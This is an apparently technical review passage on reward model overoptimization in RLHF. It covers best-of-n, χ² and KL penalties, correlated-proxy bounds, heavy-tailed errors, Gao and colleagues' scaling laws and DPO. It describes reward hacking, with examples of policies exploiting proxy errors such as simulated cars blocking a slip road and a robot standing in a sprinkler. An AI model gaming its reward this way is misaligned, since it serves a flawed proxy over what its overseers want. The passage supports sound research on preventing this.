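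The best n can also grow much more slowly than the formula implies. Suppose the better policy makes no response more than C times as likely as the original policy does, as with the policy that gives only the best tenth of responses. The C/n term then becomes e^(−n/C), and the best n is about C·log(1/ε). Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 only doubles the best n. Once n is a few times C, the sample almost certainly contains a good response, so further draws add little even if the reward model is excellent. The two-thirds power rule applies to better policies that favour a few responses much more strongly than the rest.

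### A penalty that separates restraint from computation

In best-of-n, the number of draws determines both the chance of finding a good response and the exposure to the reward model's errors. Huang and colleagues propose a method that separates the two. It aims for the policy that maximizes the average proxy score minus β times half the χ² divergence, which is

π(y) = π₀(y) · max(0, (r̂(y) − t)/β),

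where the cut-off t makes the probabilities add up to one. The method draws a batch of responses to estimate t. It then goes through the responses and accepts each with a probability proportional to (r̂(y) − t)/β, never accepting one that scores below t.

This policy is much less extreme than one optimized with a KL penalty, because the probability of a response grows linearly with its score instead of exponentially. If scores range from 0 to 1 and the penalty is 0.1, optimizing with a χ² penalty makes no response more than 11 times as likely as it was before. Optimizing with a KL penalty of the same size could make a response up to 22,000 times as likely.

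The bound on regret for this method, again without constants, is

√C·ε + β·C + ε²/β.

The β·C term is the cost of holding back, and ε²/β is the harm from exploiting the reward model's errors. They are equal when

β = ε/√C,

and the whole bound is then proportional to √C·ε. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a regret below a quarter of √C·ε when C is at least 16, so only the constant leaves room for improvement. Halving the reward model's error halves the best penalty. With β fixed, drawing more responses brings the policy closer to its target without weakening the guarantee.

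Huang and colleagues compared this method with best-of-n at 8,192 draws per question, using the small language model Phi-3-Mini and four reward models. On GSM8K, a set of primary-school mathematics problems, best-of-n with the smallest reward model lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the language model's own, while the penalized method raised it by 0.9%. With the two largest reward models, both methods improved accuracy by 12% to 13%, and best-of-n did very slightly better.

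This fits the prediction that a better proxy needs less restraint. But the four reward models differ in many ways besides accuracy, and many of the differences between the two methods were within the margin of error. The comparison also used the best β for each case, which favours the penalized method.

### What more comparisons do to the best n and the best penalty

The amount of data affects these formulas only through ε. Huang and colleagues, in their paper on KL regularization, show explicitly how the penalty depends on the amount of data for a related method that learns a policy directly from comparisons. They assume that people choose as the Bradley–Terry model predicts and that the model can express the best policy, so there is no misspecification. Under these assumptions, their suggested penalty falls toward zero in proportion to 1/√M, where M is the number of comparisons. A hundred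 times as many comparisons makes the penalty a tenth as large.

The next calculation is an illustration that does not appear in either paper. It adds misspecification by supposing that

ε² = 0.01 + 100/M.

The 0.01 is a permanent squared error, or a typical error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The 100/M is estimation error. The table uses C = 10 and drops all constants and logarithms.

| Comparisons, M | Best n with misspecification | Best n without | Best β with misspecification | Best β without |
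|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 0.105 | 0.100 |
| 10,000 | 17 | 21.5 | 0.045 | 0.032 |
| 100,000 | 21 | 46 | 0.033 | 0.010 |
| 1,000,000 | 21.5 | 100 | 0.032 | 0.003 |
| Unlimited | 21.5 | Unlimited | 0.032 | 0 |

With 1,000 comparisons, misspecification hardly matters because estimation error is ten times as large as misspecification error. The two are equal at 10,000 comparisons, and soon after that the best amount of restraint stops falling. Going from 100,000 comparisons to a million raises the best n by only half a response, whereas without misspecification the best n would more than double.

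The table shows the shape of the relationship, not values to use in practice. The values of n with misspecification are all slightly below C·log(1/ε), the point at which the best-of-n bound starts to apply. At 1,000 comparisons, √C·ε is more than 1, so the guarantee for the penalized method is uninformative for rewards between 0 and 1.

Judging by the formulas, ignoring the floor is also more dangerous in optimization than in fitting. In the earlier shrinkage table, choosing the shrinkage with held-out readings raised the squared error by at most 25%. But if an engineer optimizing with a million comparisons wrongly assumes no misspecification and sets β to 0.003, the two terms that depend on β add up to about 3.2, compared with 0.64 at the best β. As M grows, the mistaken β keeps shrinking, so the bound grows without limit. Once the bound exceeds the range of the rewards, it is worthless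 as a guarantee, because the actual loss can't exceed that range anyway.

### Restraint from the correlation between proxy and truth

In practice, engineers know neither C nor ε. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, derive a penalty from a single number, r, the correlation between the proxy reward and the true reward over the situations and actions that the starting policy produces. The proxy can still be badly wrong for situations and actions that the starting policy rarely produces. They define reward hacking as optimizing a correlated proxy and ending up with less true reward than the starting policy had.

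The proof is short. Rescale both rewards to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the starting policy, then subtract r times the true reward from the proxy. The remainder is the part of the proxy that is uncorrelated with the truth, and its variance is 1 − r². By the same Cauchy–Schwarz argument as before, optimization can raise the average of this remainder by at most √((1 − r²)·χ²). Any further gain in the proxy has to come from the true reward, so

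gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × (gain in proxy − √((1 − r²)·χ²)),

with both gains in standard deviations. In the proxy's original units, the policy should therefore maximize the average proxy reward minus w·√χ², where the penalty weight is

w = σ√(1 − r²)

and σ is the proxy's standard deviation.

For example, suppose that r = 0.8, the proxy scores follow a normal distribution, and the policy keeps only the top-scoring half of responses. The proxy rises by 0.80 standard deviations and χ² is 1, so the theorem guarantees a true gain of at least 0.25 standard deviations. If the policy keeps only the top 1%, the proxy rises by 2.7 standard deviations, but χ² is 99 and the theorem doesn't rule out a large loss. If the true reward and the proxy were jointly normal, the true reward would rise by 2.1 standard deviations. The theorem's guarantee is much weaker because it also covers cases where the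 proxy's errors are concentrated among its highest scores.

Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge another limitation. In some cases they construct, a policy could improve both rewards, but the guaranteed gain is never above zero. Their objective then prevents reward hacking but may recommend no change from the starting policy.

Their penalty is closely related to Huang and colleagues'. The weight w is the standard deviation of the part of the proxy unrelated to the truth, so it corresponds to ε. Since the penalty applies to the square root of χ², a small further increase in χ² is penalized as much as it would be with β = w/√χ². This matches β = ε/√C when the policy has moved about as far as the better policy.

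### A cap on the correlation is a floor on restraint

As data grows, r approaches 1 only if unlimited data would give the right reward. Under misspecification, r approaches a cap below 1, and w can't fall below σ√(1 − cap²). With a cap of 0.9, that minimum is 0.44σ.

In the example of noisy readings with a shared offset, w² equals the best ridge penalty if the average reading is the proxy for quality. Both are 100 divided by the number of readings, plus 0.25. The weight w is therefore 3.2 with 10 readings, 1.1 with 100 and 0.59 with 1,000, and it never falls below 0.5.

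The cap also depends on the starting policy, because r is a correlation over the responses that policy produces. If a new starting policy's responses are all fairly good, they differ less in quality, so r is lower unless the proxy's errors shrink as well. Engineers who repeatedly optimize a policy and start again from the result therefore can't assume that r has stayed the same.

### Experiments in five environments

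Laidlaw and colleagues tested several penalties in five environments where optimizing the proxy without restraint leads to reward hacking:

- In a traffic simulator, a few self-driving cars should reduce everyone's commuting time. The proxy rewards average speed, and the cars learn to block a motorway slip road so that traffic already on the motorway can move freely.
- In a pandemic simulator, the policy sets the level of restrictions, and the proxy leaves out their political cost.
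- In a simulator of diabetes patients, the policy gives insulin. The true reward measures the patient's health, while the proxy puts more weight on the cost of insulin.
- In RLHF, a small reward model is the proxy and a larger one supplies the gold reward.
- In a small grid world, a robot waters tomatoes. The proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where all of the tomatoes appear to be watered.

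The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, with traffic and glucose in thousands. Higher numbers are better, so −1.15 is better than −2.28.

| Environment | Starting policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on situations and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
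| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not tested |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The policy ended up worse than the starting policy in every environment when trained without a penalty, but better in all of them with the χ² penalty. The penalized policy achieved about 85% of the improvement from training on the true reward in traffic and glucose control, but only 11% in the pandemic simulator. A proxy that leaves out an important part of the true reward may not contain enough information to produce a much better policy, whatever the penalty.

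The KL penalty in the table compares only the actions that the two policies would take in the same situation, so it can miss small changes that add up. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step looks similar to the starting policy, but over time the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range. The χ² penalty catches this because it also compares how often the two policies reach each situation. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no penalty on actions alone can guarantee an improvement in tasks with many steps.

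For a chatbot that gives a single response to each prompt, the two comparisons are equivalent, so the only remaining choice is between KL and χ². The evidence for choosing between them is weak. In RLHF, the χ² penalty did better by 0.13, but the standard deviation between runs with the KL penalty was 0.27.

These experiments support restraint but don't test how it should change with data, because each proxy was fixed. Laidlaw and colleagues also chose the best weight for each penalty using the true reward, which engineers normally can't do.

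### Planning for the worst reward that fits the correlation

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, use the same correlation but look for the policy that does best under the worst true reward consistent with it. With both rewards in standard deviations, their policy maximizes

r × (gain in proxy) − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − (gain in proxy)²).

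Subtracting the squared gain makes the penalty smaller when the policy's movement mainly raises the proxy, and larger when much of the movement doesn't. This gives a tighter guarantee. When the policy keeps the better-scoring half of responses and r = 0.8, the guaranteed true gain is 0.28 standard deviations, compared with 0.25 from Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem.

Dividing the objective by r shows that the penalty weight relative to the proxy is √(1 − r²)/r. This is close to Laidlaw and colleagues' weight for a good proxy (0.48 versus 0.44 at r = 0.9) but much larger for a poor one. At r = 0.3 it is 3.2, while theirs is 0.95 and can never exceed 1. As before, capping r sets a minimum for the weight.

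Liu and colleagues report that, in the same five environments, their method achieved better worst-case rewards than Laidlaw and colleagues' method and similar true rewards. The better worst-case rewards are partly to be expected, since their method optimizes for the worst case. They also improved the older method just by training its estimate of the divergence for longer. With the original, less accurate estimate, policies spent more time in situations that the starting policy never reached. A penalty with the right weight can therefore still fail because the measured divergence is wrong.

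Liu and colleagues still had to choose r. They tried several values and kept the one whose policy had the best worst-case reward. The chosen r was 0.3 for traffic, 0.7 for the pandemic, 0.9 for glucose and 0.4 for the other two. They acknowledge that nobody has a principled way to choose r.

Held-out comparisons contain the same label error, so they would not solve the problem. In the noisy-readings example with 10,000 readings per response, an engineer who treated held-out readings as the truth would set w to 0.1, but the correct value is 0.51.

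## When is restraint unnecessary, and when does it fail?

The formulas for the best n and the best penalty use only the size of a reward model's error, because they guard against the worst error of that size. Many errors are less harmful than the worst case, and with some of them the best policy optimizes its proxy without restraint. With other errors, a KL penalty gives no protection.

### When the caution is already in the estimate

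In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) explain that when someone picks the option with the highest estimated value, that estimate is probably too high, even if every estimate is right on average. This is because an option is more likely to have the highest estimate if its value was overestimated. In their simplest example, three options are each worth exactly zero, and the estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, which is also the expected disappointment. With 30 such options, the expected disappointment is about 2, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

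The disappointment shrinks when the options' true values differ. If the three true values are one standard deviation apart, it is 0.54, and the best option is chosen 73% of the time. These figures come from Smith and Winkler (2007), who corrected the first from 0.22 after finding a simulation error.

An option can be the right choice even if it turns out worse than estimated. To correct the estimates, Smith and Winkler propose combining each one with a prior, using Bayes' rule, and choosing the option with the highest posterior mean. If all options have the same prior and equally precise estimates, this shrinks every estimate by the same factor and leaves the ranking unchanged, so the decision-maker makes the same choice but expects less from it.

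Using posterior means instead of raw averages can change the choice when some estimates are more precise than others. In the earlier example of noisy readings, without the offset, quality has a variance of 1 and each reading has a noise variance of 100. Suppose response A averages 1.0 over 400 readings and response B averages 2.0 over 25. The noise variance of the average is 0.25 for A and 4 for B, so the posterior means are 1.0/1.25 = 0.8 and 2.0/5 = 0.4. Maximizing the raw average selects B, even though A is the better choice.

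If the proxy is the posterior mean, restraint in the optimization can only reduce the expected true reward. Given the data, a policy's expected true reward is its average posterior mean, so the policy with the highest average is the best one, however many comparisons there are. When data are scarce, the posterior means stay close to the prior, and optimizing them offers little gain. They spread out as data accumulate. The estimate's pull toward the prior therefore already provides all the restraint that should fall with more data.

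The argument even covers label error if the prior describes that error correctly, but this condition is hard to meet. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* objects that the adjusted values still depend on earlier judgements about value and uncertainty, so the adjustment could hide old mistakes. This is a serious problem for label error because, as the noisy readings showed, we can't learn the size of a shared offset by taking more readings. Ordinary reward models also aren't posterior means, since they are trained to produce the scores that best fit the recorded choices.

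### When the error is independent noise

Suppose the proxy equals the true reward, X, plus an error, Z. If X and Z are independent and normal with means of zero, then responses with a proxy score of p have an average true reward of

p × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

Gao and colleagues prove this formula and show that it also holds approximately when Z is not normal but stays within a narrow range. The true reward is a constant share of the proxy reward, so it rises whenever the proxy does.

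If the true reward has a variance of 1 and the error has a variance of 0.25, the true reward accounts for 80% of the proxy's variance. The best of 16 draws has an average proxy score of 1.97 and an average true reward of 1.58. With 1,000 draws, the averages are 3.62 and 2.90. The shortfall grows from 0.39 to 0.72, but the true reward also keeps rising, so no number of draws is too large, even though the error is permanent.

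In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold reward did eventually fall, so noise of this kind can't be the whole explanation. They mainly attribute the fall to responses unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the comparisons, a reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where extra length helps.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence. If the true reward has variance a, the error has variance b and their covariance is c, the share becomes

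(a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

This share is always positive when the true reward varies more than the error, but it can be negative when the error varies more. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the share is −0.25, and every step of optimization does harm. In that case, though, the proxy and the true reward are negatively correlated from the start, so a modest sample of true rewards would be enough to detect the problem.

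Majka and El-Mhamdi also show that among the highest-scoring responses, the correlation between the proxy and the true reward falls towards zero, even while the average true reward keeps rising. A weak correlation after heavy selection is therefore not evidence that further optimization is harmful.

### When extreme errors are too common

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a KL penalty can fail completely when a reward model's errors have a heavy tail. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. Power laws have heavy tails, unlike normal distributions, whose tails are light.

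For example, suppose the chance of an error larger than x is 1/x². One response in a million then has an error above 1,000. A policy that gives such responses 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, raises the average error by about 20, with a KL divergence from the original policy of only 0.08 nats. Errors above a million occur once in a trillion responses. A policy that instead gives these once in 100,000 responses also raises the average error by about 20, but with a KL divergence of only 0.00015 nats. If the error were normal with a standard deviation of 1, raising its average by 20 would require a KL divergence of 200 nats.

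Kwa and colleagues prove the general result for any proxy reward that has a heavy tail and a finite mean over the starting policy's responses. For any average proxy score and any positive divergence from the starting policy, some policy exceeds that score while staying within that divergence. This holds even if the error depends on the true reward. If the true reward has a light tail, these policies barely change its average when the divergence is small. Raising the penalty on divergence doesn't help, because the penalty for these policies can still be arbitrarily close to zero.

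The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think the score and the divergence would more likely both grow during training, in which case the true reward might grow too.

For light tails, they prove the opposite. As the weight on the KL penalty falls to zero, the true reward of the best policy grows without limit, under four conditions:

- The true reward and the error both have light tails.
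- The two are independent.
- The true reward has no upper limit.
- The proxy reward has a continuous distribution.

Here, "light" must mean thinner than any exponential. If the chance of an error above x is e^(−x) and the true reward is standard normal, the penalized objective has a best policy only when the penalty weight is above 1, and that policy's true gain is always less than 1.

The same division appears without a KL penalty, when someone keeps only the responses that score above a threshold. If the error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually brings the average true reward back to its value before selection. If the error's tail is instead thinner than any exponential, the average true reward rises without limit.

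The reassuring results assume that the proxy's error is independent of the true reward, and they can fail when it isn't. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the true reward is standard normal and the proxy is exact for every response more than one standard deviation from average. For the remaining, mediocre responses, the error is normal with a standard deviation of 2. The error has a light tail and averages zero at every level of true reward. Even so, almost all of the highest proxy scores belong to mediocre responses, so the average true reward levels off at 1 instead of growing without limit.

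Dependence between the error and the true reward can make a proxy harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a heavy-tailed error that tends to be largest where the true reward is smallest, so strong optimization drives the true reward to its minimum. In their example, the true reward falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, whereas *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes the harm as growing when the error's tail gets heavier relative to the goal's.

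### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 sequences that Llama 7B-chat had written. Pythia's scores for random tokens and Starling's scores for Llama's text were both approximately normal. The shape of the distribution of Starling's scores for random tokens was ambiguous.

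Samples of this size give little information about events rarer than one in 16,000, so they also searched directly for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for Llama's text, but Llama was extraordinarily unlikely to write it. A policy that used it 1% of the time would diverge from Llama by 13 nats and raise the average score by only about 0.02.

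This is decent evidence that these two models don't have the heavy tails that make a KL penalty fail. But Kwa and colleagues measured the tail of the proxy and inferred the tail of the error from it, and their search covered a tiny part of the possible text. They suggest that overoptimization in Gao and colleagues' experiments came from dependence between the error and the true reward.

Engineers can rule out a heavy tail by bounding the reward, but this causes problems when the true reward is heavy-tailed. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, clipping a stock-trading agent's reward would remove its incentive to seek huge gains or avoid huge losses. Bounding the reward also doesn't prevent ordinary overoptimization.

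### How often can the true reward change direction?

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a small example in which every reward is between 0 and 1:

| Response | Probability under the starting policy | True quality | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The proxy helps tell the two common responses apart, but it ranks the rare, worst response highest. With best-of-n, the average true quality rises from 0.74 with one draw to a maximum of 0.84 with four. From 19 draws onwards, it is lower than with one draw, and it approaches 0.4 as n grows.

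Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, state a theorem about the possible shapes of this curve. As n increases, the average true reward either moves in one direction throughout or has a single turning point. That leaves four shapes:

| Shape | Effect of a second draw | Effect of more draws when n is large |
|---|---|---|
| Steady improvement | Helps | Helps |
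| Reward hacking | Helps | Harms |
| "Reward grokking" | Harms | Helps |
| Immediate decline | Harms | Harms |

At large n, the effect of more optimization depends on whether the true reward rises or falls at the very top of the proxy's ranking. Khalaf and colleagues use the slope at the bottom of the ranking to predict how the curve starts, but the effect of a second draw depends on the whole ranking. If u is a response's rank, from 0 to 1, the second draw changes the average true reward by exactly twice the covariance between the true reward and u. A positive correlation therefore shows that a little optimization helps, but does not show whether more optimization helps at large n.

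Khalaf and colleagues state the theorem for any bounded true reward, but it doesn't hold that generally. Suppose that responses are worthless in the bottom half of the ranking, worth 1 from there to the 99th percentile, worthless again up to the 99.99th, and worth 1 above that. The average true reward rises to 0.93 at n = 6, falls to about 0.05 near n = 450, and is almost 1 by n = 100,000. The theorem holds if the true reward itself changes direction at most once along the ranking. Without that condition, an engineer who finds one peak while tuning n can't be sure that it is the only one.

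In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 responses to a single prompt and made the proxy match the true reward except among its highest scores, where a higher score meant a lower true reward. They compared ordinary best-of-n with a softer version that chooses randomly among the n draws, favouring higher scores. Even when only the top 5% of responses had reversed scores, the tuned softer version achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n once n reached roughly 50. The tuning requires a sample of true rewards.

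Stopping early can also be the wrong way to handle an error. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) describes a bad response whose proxy score is above the policy's current average but below the best response's score. Training can stall near the bad response before moving on to the best one, so an engineer who stopped during the stall would keep the harm and miss the later improvement.

### Errors of the same size with different shapes

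In a constructed example, two proxies have the same mean squared error, 0.09, but their errors are distributed differently. The true reward is standard normal. The first proxy has a normal error with a variance of 0.09 on every response. The second has no error on 99% of responses and a normal error with a variance of 9 on the remaining 1%, perhaps those in an unusual style that raters misjudge. Both errors are independent of the true reward, and each proxy has a correlation of 0.96 with it.

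The table shows the average true reward when a policy keeps only the highest-scoring responses. The last column adds noise from limited data, with a variance of 9, to the concentrated error.

| Share of responses kept | Error spread evenly | Error concentrated in 1% | Concentrated error plus noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.68 | 1.72 | 0.55 |
| 1% | 2.55 | 2.23 | 0.83 |
| 0.1% | 3.23 | 0.64 | 1.02 |
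| 0.01% | 3.79 | 0.84 | 1.11 |

When the error is spread evenly, stricter selection always helps, so restraint is unnecessary. When the same amount of error is concentrated in one style of response, the best policy keeps about one response in 77. Selection stricter than that mostly finds responses in the misjudged style, and the true reward falls. It eventually recovers, as Kwa and colleagues' theorem for light tails requires, but it doesn't return to its earlier peak until the policy keeps only about one response in 50 trillion.

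Removing the noise from the last column leaves the concentrated error unchanged. The true reward then more than doubles for a policy that keeps 1% of responses, but falls for one that keeps 0.1% or 0.01%. With the noise, the best policy keeps only about one response in 15,000, so in this example removing the noise, as more data would, increases the best amount of restraint. The noise had kept the misjudged style from dominating the top of the ranking by giving ordinary responses high scores too.

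An engineer who knew about the misjudged style could correct for it without any separate restraint. With the noise gone, a response that scores 3 has an expected true reward of 2.6, while a response that scores 6 has only 0.6, so the engineer would choose the one that scores 3.

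## Why do larger reward models overoptimize less, and what does that result leave out?

In the constructed examples so far, we know the true reward of every response. Experiments on real language models use a gold reward instead, and most follow the design Gao and colleagues introduced in 2022 with models from the GPT-3 family.

### The experiment

The policy was a 1.2-billion-parameter language model already trained on human demonstrations to follow instructions. It wrote pairs of responses to the same prompts, and the 6-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled 100,000 pairs, always preferring the response it scored higher. Gao and colleagues set aside 10,000 of these comparisons for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The labels contain no random mistakes, so estimation error comes only from the limited number of comparisons.

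They then optimized against each proxy in two ways: best-of-n, with up to 60,000 draws, and proximal policy optimization (a standard reinforcement learning algorithm), mostly without a KL penalty. They measured the gold reward throughout, on a scale where the starting policy averages 0 and the gold scores have a standard deviation of 1.

One prompt in the paper is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Under a proxy with 12 million parameters, the highest-scoring of 10 draws was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The highest-scoring of 100 draws was a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Results for single prompts are erratic, but the average over many prompts follows a smooth curve.

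### Two laws and their peaks

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Gao and colleagues found that the average gold reward, R, follows

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

In both laws, α describes how quickly the gold reward rises at first, and β describes how strongly further optimization erodes that gain. Both constants depend on the reward model and the method, so a β from one law is not comparable with a β from the other.

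Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n law from data with up to 1,000 draws, or about 6 nats, and the law then predicted the results up to 60,000 draws, or about 10 nats. The law for reinforcement learning can't be exactly right for very small d, because its slope goes to infinity as d approaches zero. They tried a version without this defect, but it extrapolated worse.

Setting the derivative of each law to zero gives the peak. For best-of-n, the derivative is α − 2βd, so the peak is at

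d* = α/(2β).

The divergence there is α²/(4β²) nats, and the gold reward is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the derivative is α − β − β log d, so the peak is at

d* = exp(α/β − 1),

and the gold reward there is β·d*. With α fixed, a smaller β moves both peaks to a larger divergence, which means that less restraint is best.

As an invented example, suppose that α = 1 and that a larger reward model reduces β from 0.20 to 0.16. The best-of-n peak moves from 6.25 to about 9.8 nats, and the peak reward rises from 1.25 to 1.56. The best n grows from about 1,400 draws to about 47,000. But an engineer who switched to the larger reward model and kept the old budget of 6.25 nats would get a reward of 1.50, so four-fifths of the improvement comes from the better proxy and one-fifth from relaxing the restraint.

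The peak for reinforcement learning is more sensitive to β because β appears inside an exponential. If α = 1 and β falls by the same 20%, from 0.50 to 0.40, the best divergence rises from 7.4 to 20 nats.

### The effect of reward model size

With the same policy and the same 90,000 training comparisons, larger reward models led to higher gold rewards and later peaks. For reinforcement learning, a single α fitted reward models of every size, so the whole improvement came from a smaller β. For best-of-n, both α and β changed smoothly, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the parameter count.

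Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in gold reward to unfamiliar responses, and they interpret the decrease in β as a sign that larger reward models handle those responses better. They expect fresh comparisons collected during training to help in the same way. They attribute part of the shortfall in α to error that behaves like independent noise. In a discussion of the paper, a reader doubted that the two kinds of error separate cleanly. Leo Gao replied that some noise-like error does, but agreed that the rest is "a bit blurry".

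A simpler explanation is that larger reward models reproduce the gold labels more accurately. They have less capacity error, and Gao and colleagues found that they generally also learn faster from additional comparisons, which reduces estimation error. If this is the whole explanation, two reward models that predict held-out labels equally well should withstand optimization equally well, even if one is larger and the other was trained on more data. Gao and colleagues compared many combinations of model size and data size under best-of-n and found what they call weak evidence for this prediction.

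### The effect of more comparisons

More comparisons also raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimization, but only once there were more than about 2,000. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. A model that guesses has a loss of log 2, or 0.693, and the average loss was still 0.686 with 2,000 comparisons. It fell to 0.655 with 8,000.

Repeating the same comparisons did not have the same effect as adding new ones. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons take as many training steps as one pass over 8,000, but the four passes gave a loss of 0.684 and no improvement in gold reward.

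Larger reward models did not need noticeably fewer comparisons to pass the threshold. Gao and colleagues say this contradicts other findings inside OpenAI, so it may be peculiar to their setup. They also found no clean rule for how α and β depend on the number of comparisons, though Aouad and colleagues later proposed a law for this. The 2022 experiment therefore supports using less restraint with more data, but does not establish how much less.

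### Larger policies and the KL penalty

Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence for both. The gap between proxy and gold rewards was also almost the same. The larger policy did not appear to need more restraint, although a more capable policy might be expected to find a reward model's errors sooner. It started with a higher gold reward and gained less from optimization. The pattern was similar when they repeated the comparison with a much larger reward model.

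Two sizes are too few to establish a trend. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026), which reviews and measures how safety problems change with model size, lists this result as a weak dependence seen at two sizes. It also cites earlier work in which more capable agents often exploited badly specified rewards more.

In Gao and colleagues' runs, a KL penalty worked much like early stopping, though this may depend on the settings. At any given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy reward but left the gold reward unchanged, so the gap between them widened.

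A reader pointed out that this can't hold for a nearly perfect proxy. If the proxy and gold rewards are almost identical, anything that raises one at a given divergence must raise the other too. leogao guessed that penalized runs need more steps to reach the same divergence and exploit the reward model further in those extra steps. This effect might vanish with a good enough reward model.

Best-of-n and reinforcement learning look much more alike when we measure the amount of optimization by the proxy reward instead of the divergence. Reinforcement learning has a larger gap between proxy and gold rewards at first, but eventually reaches a higher peak gold reward.

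### Training directly on preferences

Some methods don't train a separate reward model. The best known, direct preference optimization (DPO), starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, in which π is proportional to π₀·e^(r/τ). Solving for the reward gives r = τ·log(π/π₀), plus a constant for each prompt. DPO puts this implied reward into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts the policy to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. A smaller τ still means less restraint.

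In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues tested whether these methods overoptimize too. They trained models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using 92,000 human comparisons between summaries. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. IPO replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared loss, and SLiC replaces it with a hinge loss. For each method and model size, they tried seven values of τ. They used GPT-4 to estimate how often the models' summaries were better than the ones in the dataset.

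All three methods overoptimized, with the win rate rising and then declining as τ fell and the divergence grew. The smallest model moved furthest from its starting policy for a given τ, and its win rate began to decline almost at once. The largest model was less prone to overoptimization and showed little or none with IPO.

The law for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the divergence. But a quadratic in d, which is the form of the best-of-n law, fitted about as well. So these results confirm that there is a peak, but they don't show which law is right.

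Rafailov and colleagues also found a possible reason why small models do worse. The length of a response predicted its implied reward much better in the smallest model than in the other two. A model with little capacity seems to rely on simple features such as length. Length was also a better predictor when the divergence budget was small, so restraint can itself push a policy towards a crude feature of the data.

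With a large divergence budget, the best win rate came after a quarter of the training data, or about 23,000 comparisons. In these methods, each new comparison adds information but also moves the policy further from its start, so a run over one dataset mixes the effect of more data with that of more optimization. The early peak therefore does not mean that the other 69,000 comparisons were harmful. Separating the two effects would require training on datasets of different sizes and finding the best τ for each.

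The methods can also go wrong because the comparisons leave much of the policy undetermined. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with three responses and two contradictory comparisons. Response 1 beats response 2 in one comparison and loses to it in the other. The DPO loss is lowest whenever responses 1 and 2 are equally likely, so a policy can minimize it by splitting its probability evenly between them or by almost always giving response 3, which appears in neither comparison, and giving the other two equally rarely.

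The effect of size is harder to interpret here than in Gao and colleagues' experiment, because a single network is both the policy and the reward model. A larger network might do better because it represents preferences more accurately or because it is better at writing summaries. Among models of the same size, Rafailov and colleagues found no clear relationship between how accurately the implied reward predicted human choices and the quality of the summaries.

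### An experiment with no label error

In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the same gold model supplies both the labels and the final score. In the division of errors used earlier, this means r_L equals r*, so label error is zero. The remaining errors are estimation error, because there are only 90,000 comparisons, and capacity error, because the proxies are smaller than the gold model.

The errors from limited proxy size and limited data can both shrink to almost nothing. The proxies and the gold model share the GPT-3 architecture, and the largest proxy is half the gold model's size. A proxy as large as the gold model, trained on unlimited comparisons with good coverage, could in principle reproduce its rankings. Optimizing that proxy would be the same as optimizing the gold reward, so overoptimization would be impossible. This kind of experiment can therefore show how quickly the best amount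 of restraint falls, but it could not have revealed a minimum amount that label error makes necessary.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that experimenters make the gold model much larger than the proxy to imitate human preferences that are too complex for any finite network to capture. This setup imitates errors from the proxy's limited capacity well enough, but not errors from people who consistently prefer the wrong response.

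Gao and colleagues call this gap between labels and human intent the main limitation of their work. leogao went further and wrote that it "plausibly contains a majority of the difficulty of outer alignment", the problem of giving an AI system an objective that matches what people want. He also thought regularization helps a lot but fails when the data are wrong or the simplest pattern that fits them is bad.

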